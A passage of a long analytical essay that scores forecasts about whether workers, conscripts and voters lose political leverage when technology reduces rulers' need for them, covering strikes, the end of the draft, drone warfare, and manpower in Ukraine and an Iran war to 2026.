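Polish workers founded Solidarity in 1980, the year Gorz published *Farewell to the Working Class*. Its part in ending communist rule is hard to fit into any of the six forecasts, because industrial workers led the movement and used strikes to gain power. The workers had less control over what came next. The government that Solidarity's leaders formed in 1989 closed or sold many state factories, and the Gdańsk shipyard, where the union began, went bankrupt in 1996.

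In 2016 workers showed that they could still upset a government without striking. In Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, about 64 per cent of voters who were manual workers or had no job chose to leave, according to a large poll on the day. Donald Trump won the American presidency that November because of a combined lead of fewer than 80,000 votes in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, three states that had lost many factory jobs. Workers did not decide either vote alone. By one estimate most Leave voters were middle class, partly because middle-class people were more likely to vote.

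Many British voters who chose to leave the European Union in 2016 wanted less immigration, but net migration reached about 900,000 in the year to June 2023, far above any level before the referendum. They had been able to reject the existing policy, but they had no organisation to bargain for them over the new one.

Strikes have also recovered somewhat since 2020. Lesch (2025), in *Germany's Changing Industrial Relations*, finds that they are still declining in most of 25 OECD countries but have clearly increased in Finland, Canada, the United States and Britain. Canada lost 4.3 million working days to work stoppages in 2025, the most since 1990, according to The Maple (2026). That August, Air Canada flight attendants defied a federal order to return to work and reached a deal within days. In October, Alberta passed a law forcing about 51,000 striking teachers back to work.

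Most of this activity is in work that machines have hardly touched. *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that health and social care accounted for 40 per cent of American strikers in 2025 and public administration for another 30 per cent. *Nearly four million working days lost to industrial action in past year* (Morning Star) reports that health, education, post and rail accounted for 96 per cent of the 3.9 million days lost in Britain in the year to mid-2023. Britain had lost 29 million days in 1979, so this was a revival from a very low base. Hobsbawm had foreseen this change. A nurses' strike costs the government little money and puts pressure on it mainly because patients vote.

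### Why the vote lasted longer than the strike

Machines, imports, replacement staff and stockpiles, such as the coal Thatcher's government built up, all reduce the harm a strike does, and a law can make striking too expensive for the union. A vote counts the same whether the voter builds cars or has been out of work for ten years, and no government can stockpile votes. Voting also costs no wages, and because the state sets the date, voters need much less organisation than strikers do.

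Pensioners are good evidence that this leverage doesn't depend on work. They cannot strike, yet public pensions are the largest item of social spending in the OECD. In France in 2023, unions held weeks of strikes and brought more than a million people onto the streets to stop the government from raising the pension age from 62 to 64. The government raised it anyway. An election in 2024 then left no party with a majority, and in late 2025 a prime minister who needed Socialist votes to stay in office suspended the reform.

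Workers' votes seem to count for less when workers are not organised. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring American counties across state borders where only one state had passed a "right-to-work" law, which bars unions from requiring fees from the workers they represent. The laws cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points and turnout by about two. Fewer people from working-class jobs then won office. Unions had evidently been telling members what was at stake in elections and getting them to vote.

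The vote also has to be enforced, because it works only while governments that lose elections leave office. In Berlin in 1920, it took a general strike to bring the elected ministers back. No one can tell from the years 1964 to 2026 whether the vote would survive if rulers stopped needing people's work, because they needed it throughout. The OECD (2026) counted a record 670 million people in work across its member countries in May 2026, about 26 per cent more than in 2001, with unemployment at 4.9 per cent.

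### The score

The six writers were right that industrial work would shrink in rich countries. Bell's later figures, in New Learning Online's *Daniel Bell on the Post-Industrial Society*, show that manufacturing fell from 26 to nearly 15 per cent of the American labour force in the last quarter of the twentieth century. But other work grew, so Gorz and Rifkin were wrong that economies would need far fewer people. Unemployment in the OECD was above 8 per cent in 2010, Gorz's deadline, but this is weak support for his forecast because it followed the banking crash of 2008.

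Whether Gorz and Marcuse were right that workers would lose political power depends on what counts as power. If it means the ability to stop production and bargain as a class, private-sector workers in most rich countries had lost much of it by 2010, though laws and trade caused much of the loss that Gorz blamed on machines. By this definition, the two were partly right about power but wrong that the economy needed fewer workers. If power means the ability to remove governments and keep public benefits, workers still had it in 2026, though they had less influence over the details of policy than their numbers would suggest. By that definition, only the technical premise of the forecast was right.

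Touraine and Bell were partly right, because they foresaw the shift towards knowledge and services. Contrary to Touraine's forecast, wages remained the main cause of strikes. Bell left open who would rule, so that part of his forecast can't be scored. Hobsbawm was half right about his own time. The British Labour Party's share of the vote had fallen from 49 per cent in 1951 to 39 per cent in October 1974, but union membership was still growing and peaked at 13 million in 1979. He admits in *The forward march* (Hobsbawm and Rutherford) that he had not realised how soon the crisis would come. The Marxist writer Chris Harman complained in 1986 that people revived the thesis whenever Labour lost an election. That is a fair description of when the thesis was popular, but Hobsbawm and Gorz had both published before the 1983 defeat that Harman had in mind.

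Rifkin's forecast was wrong about work. In 2020 manufacturing still employed about one in seven workers worldwide. Many of them did not work on assembly lines, but China alone had more than 100 million factory workers. American unions still had about 14 million members in 2024, so they had not disappeared by the first of his two dates, and the second is nine years away.

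## The end of mass conscription as a test, 1945 to 2026

Rulers needed ordinary people as soldiers as well as workers, and many scholars think people won the vote, pensions and schooling partly in return for military service. If so, they should have lost something when governments stopped drafting them. The United States ended its draft in 1973, France released its last conscripts in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. Most forecasts in this history failed because rulers went on needing people. The end of conscription can show what happened when rulers largely gave up one form of that dependence.

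### Service in return for rights

The Polish-born sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the theory its main measure in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio (MPR) is the share of a population that serves in the armed forces or can be called on to serve:

$$\text{MPR} = \frac{\text{people serving or liable to be called up}}{\text{total population}}$$

Revolutionary France had 732,474 soldiers in 1794, about 2.7 per cent of its population of about 27 million. Counting reservists can change this share a great deal. France had about 800,000 soldiers in the summer of 1914, or 2 per cent of its people, but within weeks it had called up enough reservists to raise the share above 9 per cent.

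Andreski thought that a small group with a monopoly on fighting could take more from everyone else, and that expensive weapons tended to produce such groups. Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert (2011), in *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies*, built a model with the same result. Warriors in the model have to equip and train their children, so raising a child costs them more than it costs a peasant. They can keep up their numbers only if they are richer than peasants, and the more the equipment costs, the fewer and richer they become. (The model divides warriors by peasants instead of by the whole population, which makes little difference when warriors are few.)

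Having a large share of the population in uniform does not guarantee rights. North Korea has about 5 per cent of its people in uniform, nearly twice the French share of 1794, and they have no say in government. Andreski knew that armies could make a society more hierarchical, and he was gloomy about the future. In a passage quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he wrote that modern transport and organised armies made "keeping down the population of the world fairly easy". That forecast had proved wrong by 1984, thirty years later, when the United States had failed to keep down South Vietnam and the Soviet Union was failing in Afghanistan.

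The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss applied similar reasoning to welfare. His 1955 lecture *War and social policy* described how governments had worried first about the number of potential soldiers, then about their quality, then about the health of the whole population, and finally about civilians drawn directly into war. Meyer's *Welfare and Warfare* gives details of the British history. One general claimed that the army had rejected 60 per cent of potential volunteers for the South African War of 1899 to 1902. The alarm led an official committee to recommend health visitors and sterilised milk for children. By 1918 the state was paying allowances for 1.5 million soldiers' wives and 7 million children. Titmuss thought the Second World War went further because it required "virtually the effort of all citizens", who then expected help for everyone.

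War cannot fully explain the rise of welfare states. Germany introduced health insurance and old-age pensions in peacetime in the 1880s, and Sweden built one of the world's largest welfare states after staying out of both world wars.

In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the American political scientist Margaret Levi argued that people are more willing to consent to military service if they trust the government and believe that others are doing their share. In the American Civil War, a drafted man in the North could buy his way out for $300, about a year's wages for a labourer, and New Yorkers rioted over the draft in July 1863. Australian voters rejected overseas conscription in wartime referendums in 1916 and 1917. Levi's theory helps explain why governments that wanted very large armies stopped letting rich men buy substitutes, as France did in 1872.

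Scheve and Stasavage extended the idea of fair shares to taxes in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). During and just after the First World War, the United States raised its top income tax rate from 7 to 77 per cent, Britain from about 8 to 60, and France from 2 to 50. Countries that did not mobilise raised their rates much less. Scheve and Stasavage argue that the draft took poorer men's lives while owners of capital profited from the war, which made it hard to oppose a "conscription of wealth". Governments also badly needed money, but that alone does not explain why they took so much more of it from the rich.

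In *Forged Through Fire*, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth (2017) give the broadest version of the theory, arguing that modern democracy came out of wars that rulers could win only with both manpower and money. Rulers had to offer political rights to the poor, who supplied the men, and protection of property to the rich, who supplied much of the money. Governments "desperate for manpower", they write, may have to "pay more attention to the common man" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). In an extract on Marginal Revolution (2017), they also ask whether this coalition will hold once the masses matter less in war. The publisher is less cautious in its description of the book, warning that drones already give politicians less reason to listen.

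Soldiers have not always received the same reward for the same sacrifice. In *Rewarding Sacrifice*, the Israeli scholar Yagil Levy (2012) describes an "exchange rate" between military service and rights. He expects soldiers to gain more rights for their service when many people serve, the threat is serious and the public sees soldiering as a citizen's duty. He also thinks service earns rights mainly in democracies, which would explain why mass conscription has not brought rights to North Koreans.

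About 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War and came home to segregation and, in most of the South, no vote. In March 1948, while Congress considered a new peacetime draft, A. Philip Randolph told senators he would urge Black men to refuse to serve in a segregated army. The draft became law in June, and in July President Truman ordered equal treatment in the armed forces, which led to their desegregation. Truman also wanted Black votes in that November's election, so the threat was not his only reason. Still, he acted when he needed recruits and Randolph could threaten to withhold them.

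### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

If the size of armies depended on technology, a new machine could weaken this bargain without anyone intending it. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested whether army size did depend on technology, using army sizes and populations for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. An army that marched on foot had to live largely off the land around it, so a force of millions would soon have starved. Railways could bring a force that large food and ammunition, and the telegraph let generals command it. Later, satellites, lasers and guided missiles let countries hit distant targets with far fewer soldiers.

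A study of 443 cases, each a great power at war in a given year, found that the average wartime army grew from 95,000 in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth and 482,000 in the nineteenth. Over those three centuries, the average share of the population in the army stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 per cent. In the twentieth century the average army had 2.8 million members, or 3.4 per cent of the population.

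Onorato and colleagues then tested three possible turning points, comparing each country with itself over time.

| Turning point | Why they chose it | Change in army size | Change in share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | French Revolution | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859 | First major use of railways in war | About 2 million more | 2.1 percentage points higher |
| 1970 | Modern cruise missiles | About 1.2 million fewer | 2.0 percentage points lower |

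The result for 1789 is surprising because historians often date the mass army from the French call-up of 1793. In 1794 the French army was twice as large as at its previous peak, in 1747. But by 1795 the share of the population in the army had fallen back to a level ordinary for the century, and Napoleon again let rich men buy substitutes. France's army in 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's largest.

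In a more direct test, every extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, and the break in 1859 largely disappeared once the model included railways. The causation might run the other way, with countries building more railways because they wanted big armies. Onorato and colleagues respond by citing earlier research showing that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways but did not usually build more track. They also compare the British army and navy, because trains do little for sailors at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent.

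Engels correctly counted railways among the reasons a government could defeat a crowd. But railways also let governments put millions of ordinary men in uniform, which made rulers need more people.

Onorato and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about missiles is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and none against an equal. The countries that acquired cruise missiles also had nuclear weapons, which may have prevented the wars that would have required large armies. The link between missiles and smaller armies disappears when both world wars are excluded, and missiles had no clear connection with whether a country used conscription. The published version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), still concludes that precision weapons made mass armies less desirable. That is plausible, but Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, well before these missiles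 were effective, and relied partly on nuclear weapons to replace the conscripts.

The interwar forecasters, including Spengler and de Gaulle, were therefore partly right. Armies did shrink, although not because of tanks. France now has a professional army not much larger than the one de Gaulle asked for in 1934.

### What citizens lost

None of the three countries took the vote away from a large group when it ended its draft. Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act in 1975, 1982 and 2006. The Supreme Court disabled one of the act's main protections in 2013, but the draft had ended forty years earlier. Germany let 16-year-olds vote in European elections for the first time in 2024.

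| | United States | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ended or suspended | 1973 | 2001 | 2011 |
| Public social spending at about that time (% of GDP) | 13 (in 1980) | 28 | 25 |
| Public social spending in 2024 (% of GDP) | 20 | 31 | 28 |
| Top rate of income tax when the draft ended (%) | 70 | 53 | 45 |
| Top rate in 2025 (%) | 37 | 45 | 45 |

Social spending rose in all three, though ageing accounts for much of the increase. Civil liberties followed no common pattern. In the United States, Congress put new limits on domestic spying in 1978, five years after the draft ended, and loosened some surveillance rules after the September 2001 attacks. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered the American score from 94 out of 100 in 2010 to 83 in 2021. Germany's score has stayed in the low to mid-nineties since it suspended conscription.

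The American top tax rate is the best evidence for the theory. It fell from 70 per cent in 1973 to 28 per cent in 1988, and has not exceeded 40 per cent since. But Germany cut its top rate from 56 per cent in 1989 to 42 per cent in 2005 while it was still drafting young men. Sweden cut its top rate from over 80 per cent around 1980 to about 50 per cent in 1991, almost two decades before it suspended conscription. Britain, by contrast, had a top rate on earnings of 83 per cent in 1978, long after its last conscripts had left service. Taxes on the rich fell in many countries at about the same time, whether or not they had ended conscription.

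Scheve and Stasavage could reply that a peacetime draft is the wrong thing to measure. No rich Western country has since asked its whole population for a sacrifice like that of 1939 to 1945, so the argument for taxing the rich to match that sacrifice grew weaker as memory of the war faded. This explanation fits the general fall in tax rates better than the end of the draft does, but it is harder to test because the theory includes no estimate of how long the memory of a war should last.

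### Studies of conscripts

Other researchers have compared people born just too late to be drafted with slightly older people who were still subject to the draft. France exempted men born from 1979 onwards. Etienne Fize and Charles Louis-Sidois used the French reforms to estimate that military service made men about seven percentage points more likely to vote. If that is right, ending the draft reduced turnout in France, but an effect of that size, limited to the men in each new age group, would take decades to change the electorate much.

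Vincenzo Bove, Riccardo Di Leo and Marco Giani compared men on either side of the cut-off when 15 European countries ended conscription. Men who had been liable for service trusted their country's institutions less than those who had not. The researchers suggest that barracks life separates conscripts from civilian society.

A draft can also bring the conscript's family into politics. Before the American draft ended, a lottery based on birthdays decided which young men the army would call first. Tiffany Davenport found that parents whose sons drew numbers likely to be called were more likely to vote in 1972, especially in towns that had lost someone in Vietnam. Because the numbers were assigned at random, this is unusually good evidence that the risk to their sons led these parents to vote.

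All three studies compare citizens living under the same government. They can show whether service changes a person, but not whether the end of the draft made politicians care less about everyone, because that would have harmed the men on both sides of the cut-off equally.

### Why the test is not clean

After the draft ended, governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and voters could still remove them. If any one of these forms of leverage is enough to protect people's rights, ending the draft would have no visible effect on those rights. The theory could then be right that conscription helped people win their rights, even if they don't need it to keep them.

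The institutions that conscription helped to create also outlasted it. A pension scheme has millions of beneficiaries who will defend it whether or not conscription continues. Former conscripts also remained a large group. According to PRB's *America's Military Population* (2004), nearly 26 million living Americans had served in the armed forces, and 12 million of the veterans were over 60. Politicians who had grown up with the draft were still governing the United States thirty years after it ended.

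Governments also kept the power to bring conscription back. American men still have to register for a possible draft, and the German constitution still allows one. Andreski's participation ratio includes people who can be called on to serve, so it fell much less than the number of soldiers.

The end of the American draft was partly a victory for the people subject to it. During his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon promised to abolish it, at a time when the Vietnam War was unpopular and students were burning their draft cards. Because public opposition helped end the draft, its abolition does not show that the government could ignore voters.

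Defenders of the theory can still point to a change in who is rewarded. *How Do Those Who Have Served Deserve to Be Treated?* (2024), a study of British veterans, describes a suggestion that mass service once justified welfare for everyone, while professional forces now help to justify a system in which people have to earn their entitlement. A small army may therefore reward its soldiers well without giving other people a claim to anything.

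The critics' stronger historical objection is that mass military service and political rights have not always gone together. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany put more people in uniform than any democracy and gave them no political rights. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Finland did in 1906, neither after a mass war. In Switzerland, where men had to serve, women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The delay fits the idea that men saw the vote as a soldier's right, but Swiss women won it without being drafted.

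The direction of cause is also uncertain. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other governments did, after allowing for wealth, population and railways. Rulers may have granted rights to get soldiers, or people with rights may have been more willing to fight. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni take the first view in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, arguing that elites began to provide public goods so that people would accept fighting. They add that elites tried to make the population more alike. Schools could be used to teach peasants obedience as well as reading.

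The record since 1973 rules out a strong version of the theory, in which citizens quickly lose their rights when they stop serving. It does not clearly contradict a weaker version, in which mass service helps people win new rights and the lack of it makes further gains harder. Truman's order of 1948 and the wartime taxes support the weaker version.

### The return of the draft

While scholars debated what the end of conscription meant, some European governments began to bring it back. Lithuania did so in 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea. Sweden followed in 2017 because too few people were volunteering, and this time made women liable as well. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the heavy demand for soldiers on both sides, persuaded others.

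| Country | Law or decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Law of April 2023 | 11 months for men, chosen by lottery if there are too few volunteers |
| Croatia | Parliament voted in October 2025 | Two months for men, about 4,000 a year, on about €1,100 a month |
| Germany | Law in force from 1 January 2026 | Voluntary service, but men born from 2008 onwards must answer a questionnaire and later attend a medical examination |

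Denmark, which had never given up conscription, extended it to women who turned 18 after 1 July 2025. France has chosen a voluntary ten-month service and hopes to enrol 50,000 young people a year by 2035.

Germany's law is the most revealing because the government wants many more soldiers but is reluctant to force anyone to serve. The government aims to increase the active force from about 184,000 to about 260,000 by 2035 and to have another 200,000 reservists. If too few people volunteer, parliament can vote to draft men. School students went on strike in dozens of cities on the day parliament passed the law in December 2025.

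These numbers are small by historical standards. Even if Germany reaches both targets, its soldiers and reservists will be about 0.55 per cent of the population. West Germany had about 0.8 per cent in active service alone in the 1980s, when it too expected to fight the Russian army. Missiles and other machines may well have lowered the number of people a European army needs, but governments that thought they could manage with volunteers now doubt that they can. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that wars between equals can be expected to need large numbers of people, since each side can match the other's machines and the outcome then depends on those numbers. The great mechanized armies of the Second World War grew for the same reason.

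Germany is offering military volunteers about €2,600 a month before tax and help with the cost of a driving licence. Levy would call these material rewards, which soldiers can enjoy without gaining more influence over the state. The recruits already have the vote, so the government has less to offer them than it did in 1918. But Meyer points out that Britain, which wants a larger army while cutting welfare, will again need healthy young people to recruit, and that this requires spending on children years before they can enlist.

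## Drones and the public's restraint on war, 2001 to 2026

Germany's new service law reflects a belief that a war against an equally strong opponent still takes many soldiers. Wars against weaker opponents raised a different worry, because the stronger side could attack from the air and lose hardly anyone. In Afghanistan in October 2001, the United States first fired missiles in combat from a drone, an aircraft whose crew stays on the ground. About ten years later, several scholars argued that drones would let democratic governments go to war without caring much what voters thought.

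### Kant's argument and its modern versions

The forecast starts from Immanuel Kant's theory, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), of why republics should be peaceful. Kant argued that citizens who must consent to a war will be slow to do so, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and live with the debt. He argued that a monarch who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunts when he goes to war, so he can start one for trivial reasons.

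Volunteer armies had already weakened this restraint, since most citizens no longer expected to fight. In *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (2012), Singer, who studies military technology, thought drones were weakening it much further. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Bad Predator?* (2012), Singer wrote that under the new standard "presidents need to seek approval only for operations that send people into harm's way".

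Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, explained why democracies in particular would want armed drones. Voters dislike losing soldiers, paying for wars and killing civilians, and drones seem to help with all three. The qualities that make drones attractive to a peaceful public could therefore lead its government to fight more often. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps called this a moral hazard in *Drone Warfare* (2014), meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences, as a driver with full insurance might.

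In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that voters in a country with an expensive, heavily equipped army become more willing to fight because richer taxpayers cover much of the bill. If a war costs an average of $1,000 per household and the government pays for it with a flat-rate income tax, a household with half the average income pays $500. A draft, however, could take that household's son as readily as a rich family's.

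Singer and Caverley therefore disagree about what voters will think. Singer's argument implies that a president can fight a war that most people oppose or have hardly noticed, while Caverley's implies that most people will support it.

### Survey experiments

The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke write in their book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that critics of drones had relied largely on anecdotes. They tried to measure the effect of drones on public opinion with experiments. In an early one, described by the security-law website Lawfare, Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online and gave each of them a made-up news story to test whether drone strikes changed support for using force. He also varied the operation's chance of success and the likelihood that it would kill civilians. The participants did not represent the whole country, but because Walsh assigned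 the stories at random, any difference between the groups probably came from the stories.

Schulzke and Walsh (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, used experiments to examine whether reducing the risk to soldiers encourages war. Participants were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops.

Other researchers later found a possible flaw in this design. Participants told that the president had chosen drones may have guessed that the area was too dangerous for soldiers and reacted to that guess. The researchers reran the experiment three times, telling participants that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support then no longer differed between the two.

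This weakens the claim that drones themselves make force popular. In practice, though, presidents choose their weapons and benefit from whatever voters infer from the choice.

A survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany also raises doubts about the mechanism. Respondents preferred drone strikes to conventional operations, but reminding them that drones protect soldiers did not significantly increase their support, perhaps because they already knew this. Moral arguments against the strikes did reduce support, so respondents were thinking about more than their own side's losses.

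None of these experiments tests Caverley's theory, because they vary the danger to soldiers but leave out who pays. Participants also judged only a single attack. Approving of one strike is a much smaller commitment than supporting a war, although a government can move from a single strike to a war in small steps.

### Strikes without a vote

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them by drones. Congress never voted on whether to authorise any of these campaigns. Both presidents relied on a resolution to pursue those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Congress had passed three days after the attacks with one vote against. Obama's successors used it against al-Shabaab, a Somali group that did not exist in 2001.

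The American public did not object much to drone strikes. Pew Research Center polls in 2013 and 2015 found that a little under 60 per cent approved of using them against extremists. Rudolf argues in *Killing by Drones* that drones lowered the threshold for killing, and that without them Washington would hardly have sent teams to Yemen to capture or kill many of the people it targeted. If so, drones increased the use of force rather than only replacing riskier raids.

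Singer's strongest example was Libya, where Obama joined a NATO bombing campaign in March 2011. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president has to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. Obama's administration said the law did not apply, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. In June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then voted against restricting its funding. In late 2025 Donald Trump's administration used nearly the same argument to continue its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs.

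Piloted aircraft did most of the bombing in Libya, though. Presidents had also avoided Congress long before they had drones, although drones made this easier to keep up for years at a time. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a vote. In 1999 Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and no allied airman died in combat. The House split 213 to 213 on whether to approve the campaign about five weeks after it began, and the bombing continued.

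The drone campaign in Pakistan peaked at about 128 strikes in 2010 and ended in 2018. American voters had little to do with the decline. Al-Qaeda had fewer leaders left to kill, American troops were leaving Afghanistan, and Pakistan objected to the strikes and sent its own army into the area in 2014. Obama also tightened the rules in 2013, requiring near-certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians.

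Trump loosened the rules in 2017 and Joe Biden tightened them again. The military reported 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 and about ten in 2024, then more than 100 in 2025, after Trump returned to office. These swings suggest that the president's preferences determined the number of strikes, much as Singer feared.

### Drones and the shortage of soldiers in Ukraine

Russia's war with Ukraine tests whether drones also let governments use fewer people to fight a long war against a strong enemy. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, roughly three times as many as the year before, and aimed to make more than seven million drones of all kinds in 2026. Both armies watch the front constantly from the air, and a soldier who moves in daylight risks an attack within minutes.

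Machines have taken over part of the infantry's work. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors no more than twelve fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front, with drones, mines, sensors and artillery covering the gaps. But she also describes an army with little choice, because front-line units often had only 50 to 60 per cent of their intended personnel and analysts put the overall shortage at 300,000.

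Drones have not made up for Ukraine's shortage of troops. The country has too few soldiers to exploit the advantages its drones create, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026). A deputy battalion commander near Pokrovsk said he barely had enough people and equipment to hold his sector. About two million men were evading military service in March 2026, and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission.

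Casualty figures for the war are rough, and each side has reasons to distort them. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a report by Jones and McCabe from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts Russia's losses at about 1.4 million killed, wounded and missing by mid-2026, including as many as 450,000 dead. The report's estimate for Ukraine, according to The Debrief, is 525,000 to 625,000 casualties.

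The number of Ukrainian dead is especially uncertain. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* put it at 100,000 to 140,000 by December 2025. But researchers compiled a list of names with 87,000 confirmed dead and 85,900 missing. Meduza's *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) points out that the CSIS estimate is plausible only if about half of the missing are alive and the list includes everyone who has died.

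Estimates differ on whether Russia is running out of soldiers. The Insider's *Mobilization 2.0* (2026) puts recruitment at 20,000 to 30,000 people a month and cites the economist Janis Kluge's estimate of about 9,000 deaths a month, which would leave no shortage. Western officials quoted by Walker (2026), in *Russia ‘losing 6,000 more troops in Ukraine each month’*, think losses exceed recruitment by 6,000 a month. If Russia recruits about 30,000 a month, that implies losses of 36,000. For both estimates to be right, about 27,000 of those losses would have to be soldiers who were wounded, were captured or deserted.

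Ukraine's general staff counted 42,020 Russian casualties in August 2026, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). Many of the wounded return to duty, so this total overstates permanent losses. In September 2025 and again in June 2026, Vladimir Putin said about 700,000 troops were in the combat zone. If he was telling the truth, recruits were roughly replacing losses and the force had stopped growing.

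Putin's caution about mobilisation shows that he still needs people's cooperation. When he called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. Since then he has relied mostly on paid volunteers, and their bonuses have kept rising. The Insider reports that regional authorities had to find 409,000 recruits in 2026. By the end of August, about 234,000 had signed up, some 39,000 behind schedule. In *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers*, Eckel writes that the government pressures men into signing contracts because it is desperate to avoid another open mobilisation.

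Ukraine's government has also held back, refusing to draft men under 25 despite American pressure in 2024 to lower the age to 18. In June 2026 it offered infantrymen higher pay and fixed terms of service, which it might not have done if robots could have replaced them.

Ground robots still mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that they carried out 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The August figure is about 800 missions a day along a 1,250-kilometre front, or one a day for every kilometre and a half.

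Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users of ground robots, about 95 per cent of robot tasks involve supplies or evacuation and only 2 per cent involve combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Near Pokrovsk, one robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier, who survived even though a drone hit the robot. Several more soldiers might have died if they had made the trip on foot, so the robots save soldiers even though they seldom replace them in combat.

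The Ukrainian government wants robots to do more at the front. ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* ("Ukraine wants to replace a third of its infantry with robots") describes a target of at least 50,000 robots, which might eventually take over up to a third of the infantry's functions there.

### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an example of a leader fighting at a distance despite public opposition. The two countries attacked mainly with piloted aircraft and missiles, so the war is more a test of the general argument about war at a distance than of the argument about drones.

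When the war began, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only about one American in four approved of the attack. This fits Singer's account better than Caverley's, which predicts that voters will support a war if a costly air force makes it cheap for them. Public opposition did not stop the war. During its first week, the Senate voted 53 to 47 and the House 219 to 212 against resolutions to end American involvement.

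At least a dozen American service members died in the first weeks, very few for a war of this size. Most Americans felt the war through higher fuel prices, after Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Kant had listed both fighting a war and paying for it as burdens on citizens, and air power had removed only the fighting. Caverley could add that expensive fuel takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, so this war lacked the tax arrangement his theory depends on. But most people had withheld their approval before prices rose much.

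The Republicans lost control of Congress in the elections of 3 November. In *Poll*, an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, DeCamp (2026) names the war and the higher cost of living it caused as major factors. There were probably others, since the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections. Still, in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*, Lange (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the conflict. DeCamp adds that 51 per cent of Republicans agreed.

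By then the war had lasted more than eight months without a settlement. The new Congress would not meet until January 2027, and a president can veto a resolution, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump vetoed one on the war in Yemen in 2019 and one on Iran in 2020, and Congress failed to override either veto. Voters could punish the president's party for the war, but they had not been able to prevent it and could not stop it quickly.

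### Starting wars and winning them

The technical premise about starting wars is correct, because drones let a government kill people abroad at almost no risk to its own forces. Singer's main claim was about his own time, and in 2012 it was largely right. Obama had fought in Libya without congressional approval, arguing in part that Americans were in little danger, and Congress had let the strikes elsewhere continue for years. The claim was right about small campaigns, though piloted aircraft had made much of the change possible before drones.

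Sauer and Schörnig's forecast runs to 2042 and Kaag and Kreps's to 2044. So far both are partly right. Leaders need fewer people to begin a war, but the wider conclusion, that the public loses its restraint on war, is overstated. In the Iran war that restraint came late and through prices, and it led to the president's party losing control of Congress. Caverley's version fit the same war poorly, although one case is not enough to judge a theory about many countries.

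None of these writers claimed that drones would win wars. That stronger claim follows only if a government that fights with drones no longer needs soldiers, and the evidence contradicts it. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 after nearly twenty years of American drone strikes, and al-Shabaab was still fighting in 2025. In Ukraine, the technical premise was partly right, because drones let a few people hold a long stretch of front, but the premise that governments would no longer need soldiers has been wrong for both sides. Each army has used drones to kill the other's soldiers, and each government has had to replace its losses with people reluctant to fight.

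## Why the forecasts missed and how much a record of misses proves

None of the eight forecasts came true in full, though most were at least partly right about the machine.

| Forecast | Technical premise | Dependence premise | Political conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial firepower | Right in open battle | Right about European soldiers, wrong about local ones | Wrong |
| Mechanized armies and bombers | Right about tanks, wrong about bombers | Wrong | Wrong (only Spengler clearly drew one) |
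| Rule by experts | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The atomic bomb | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
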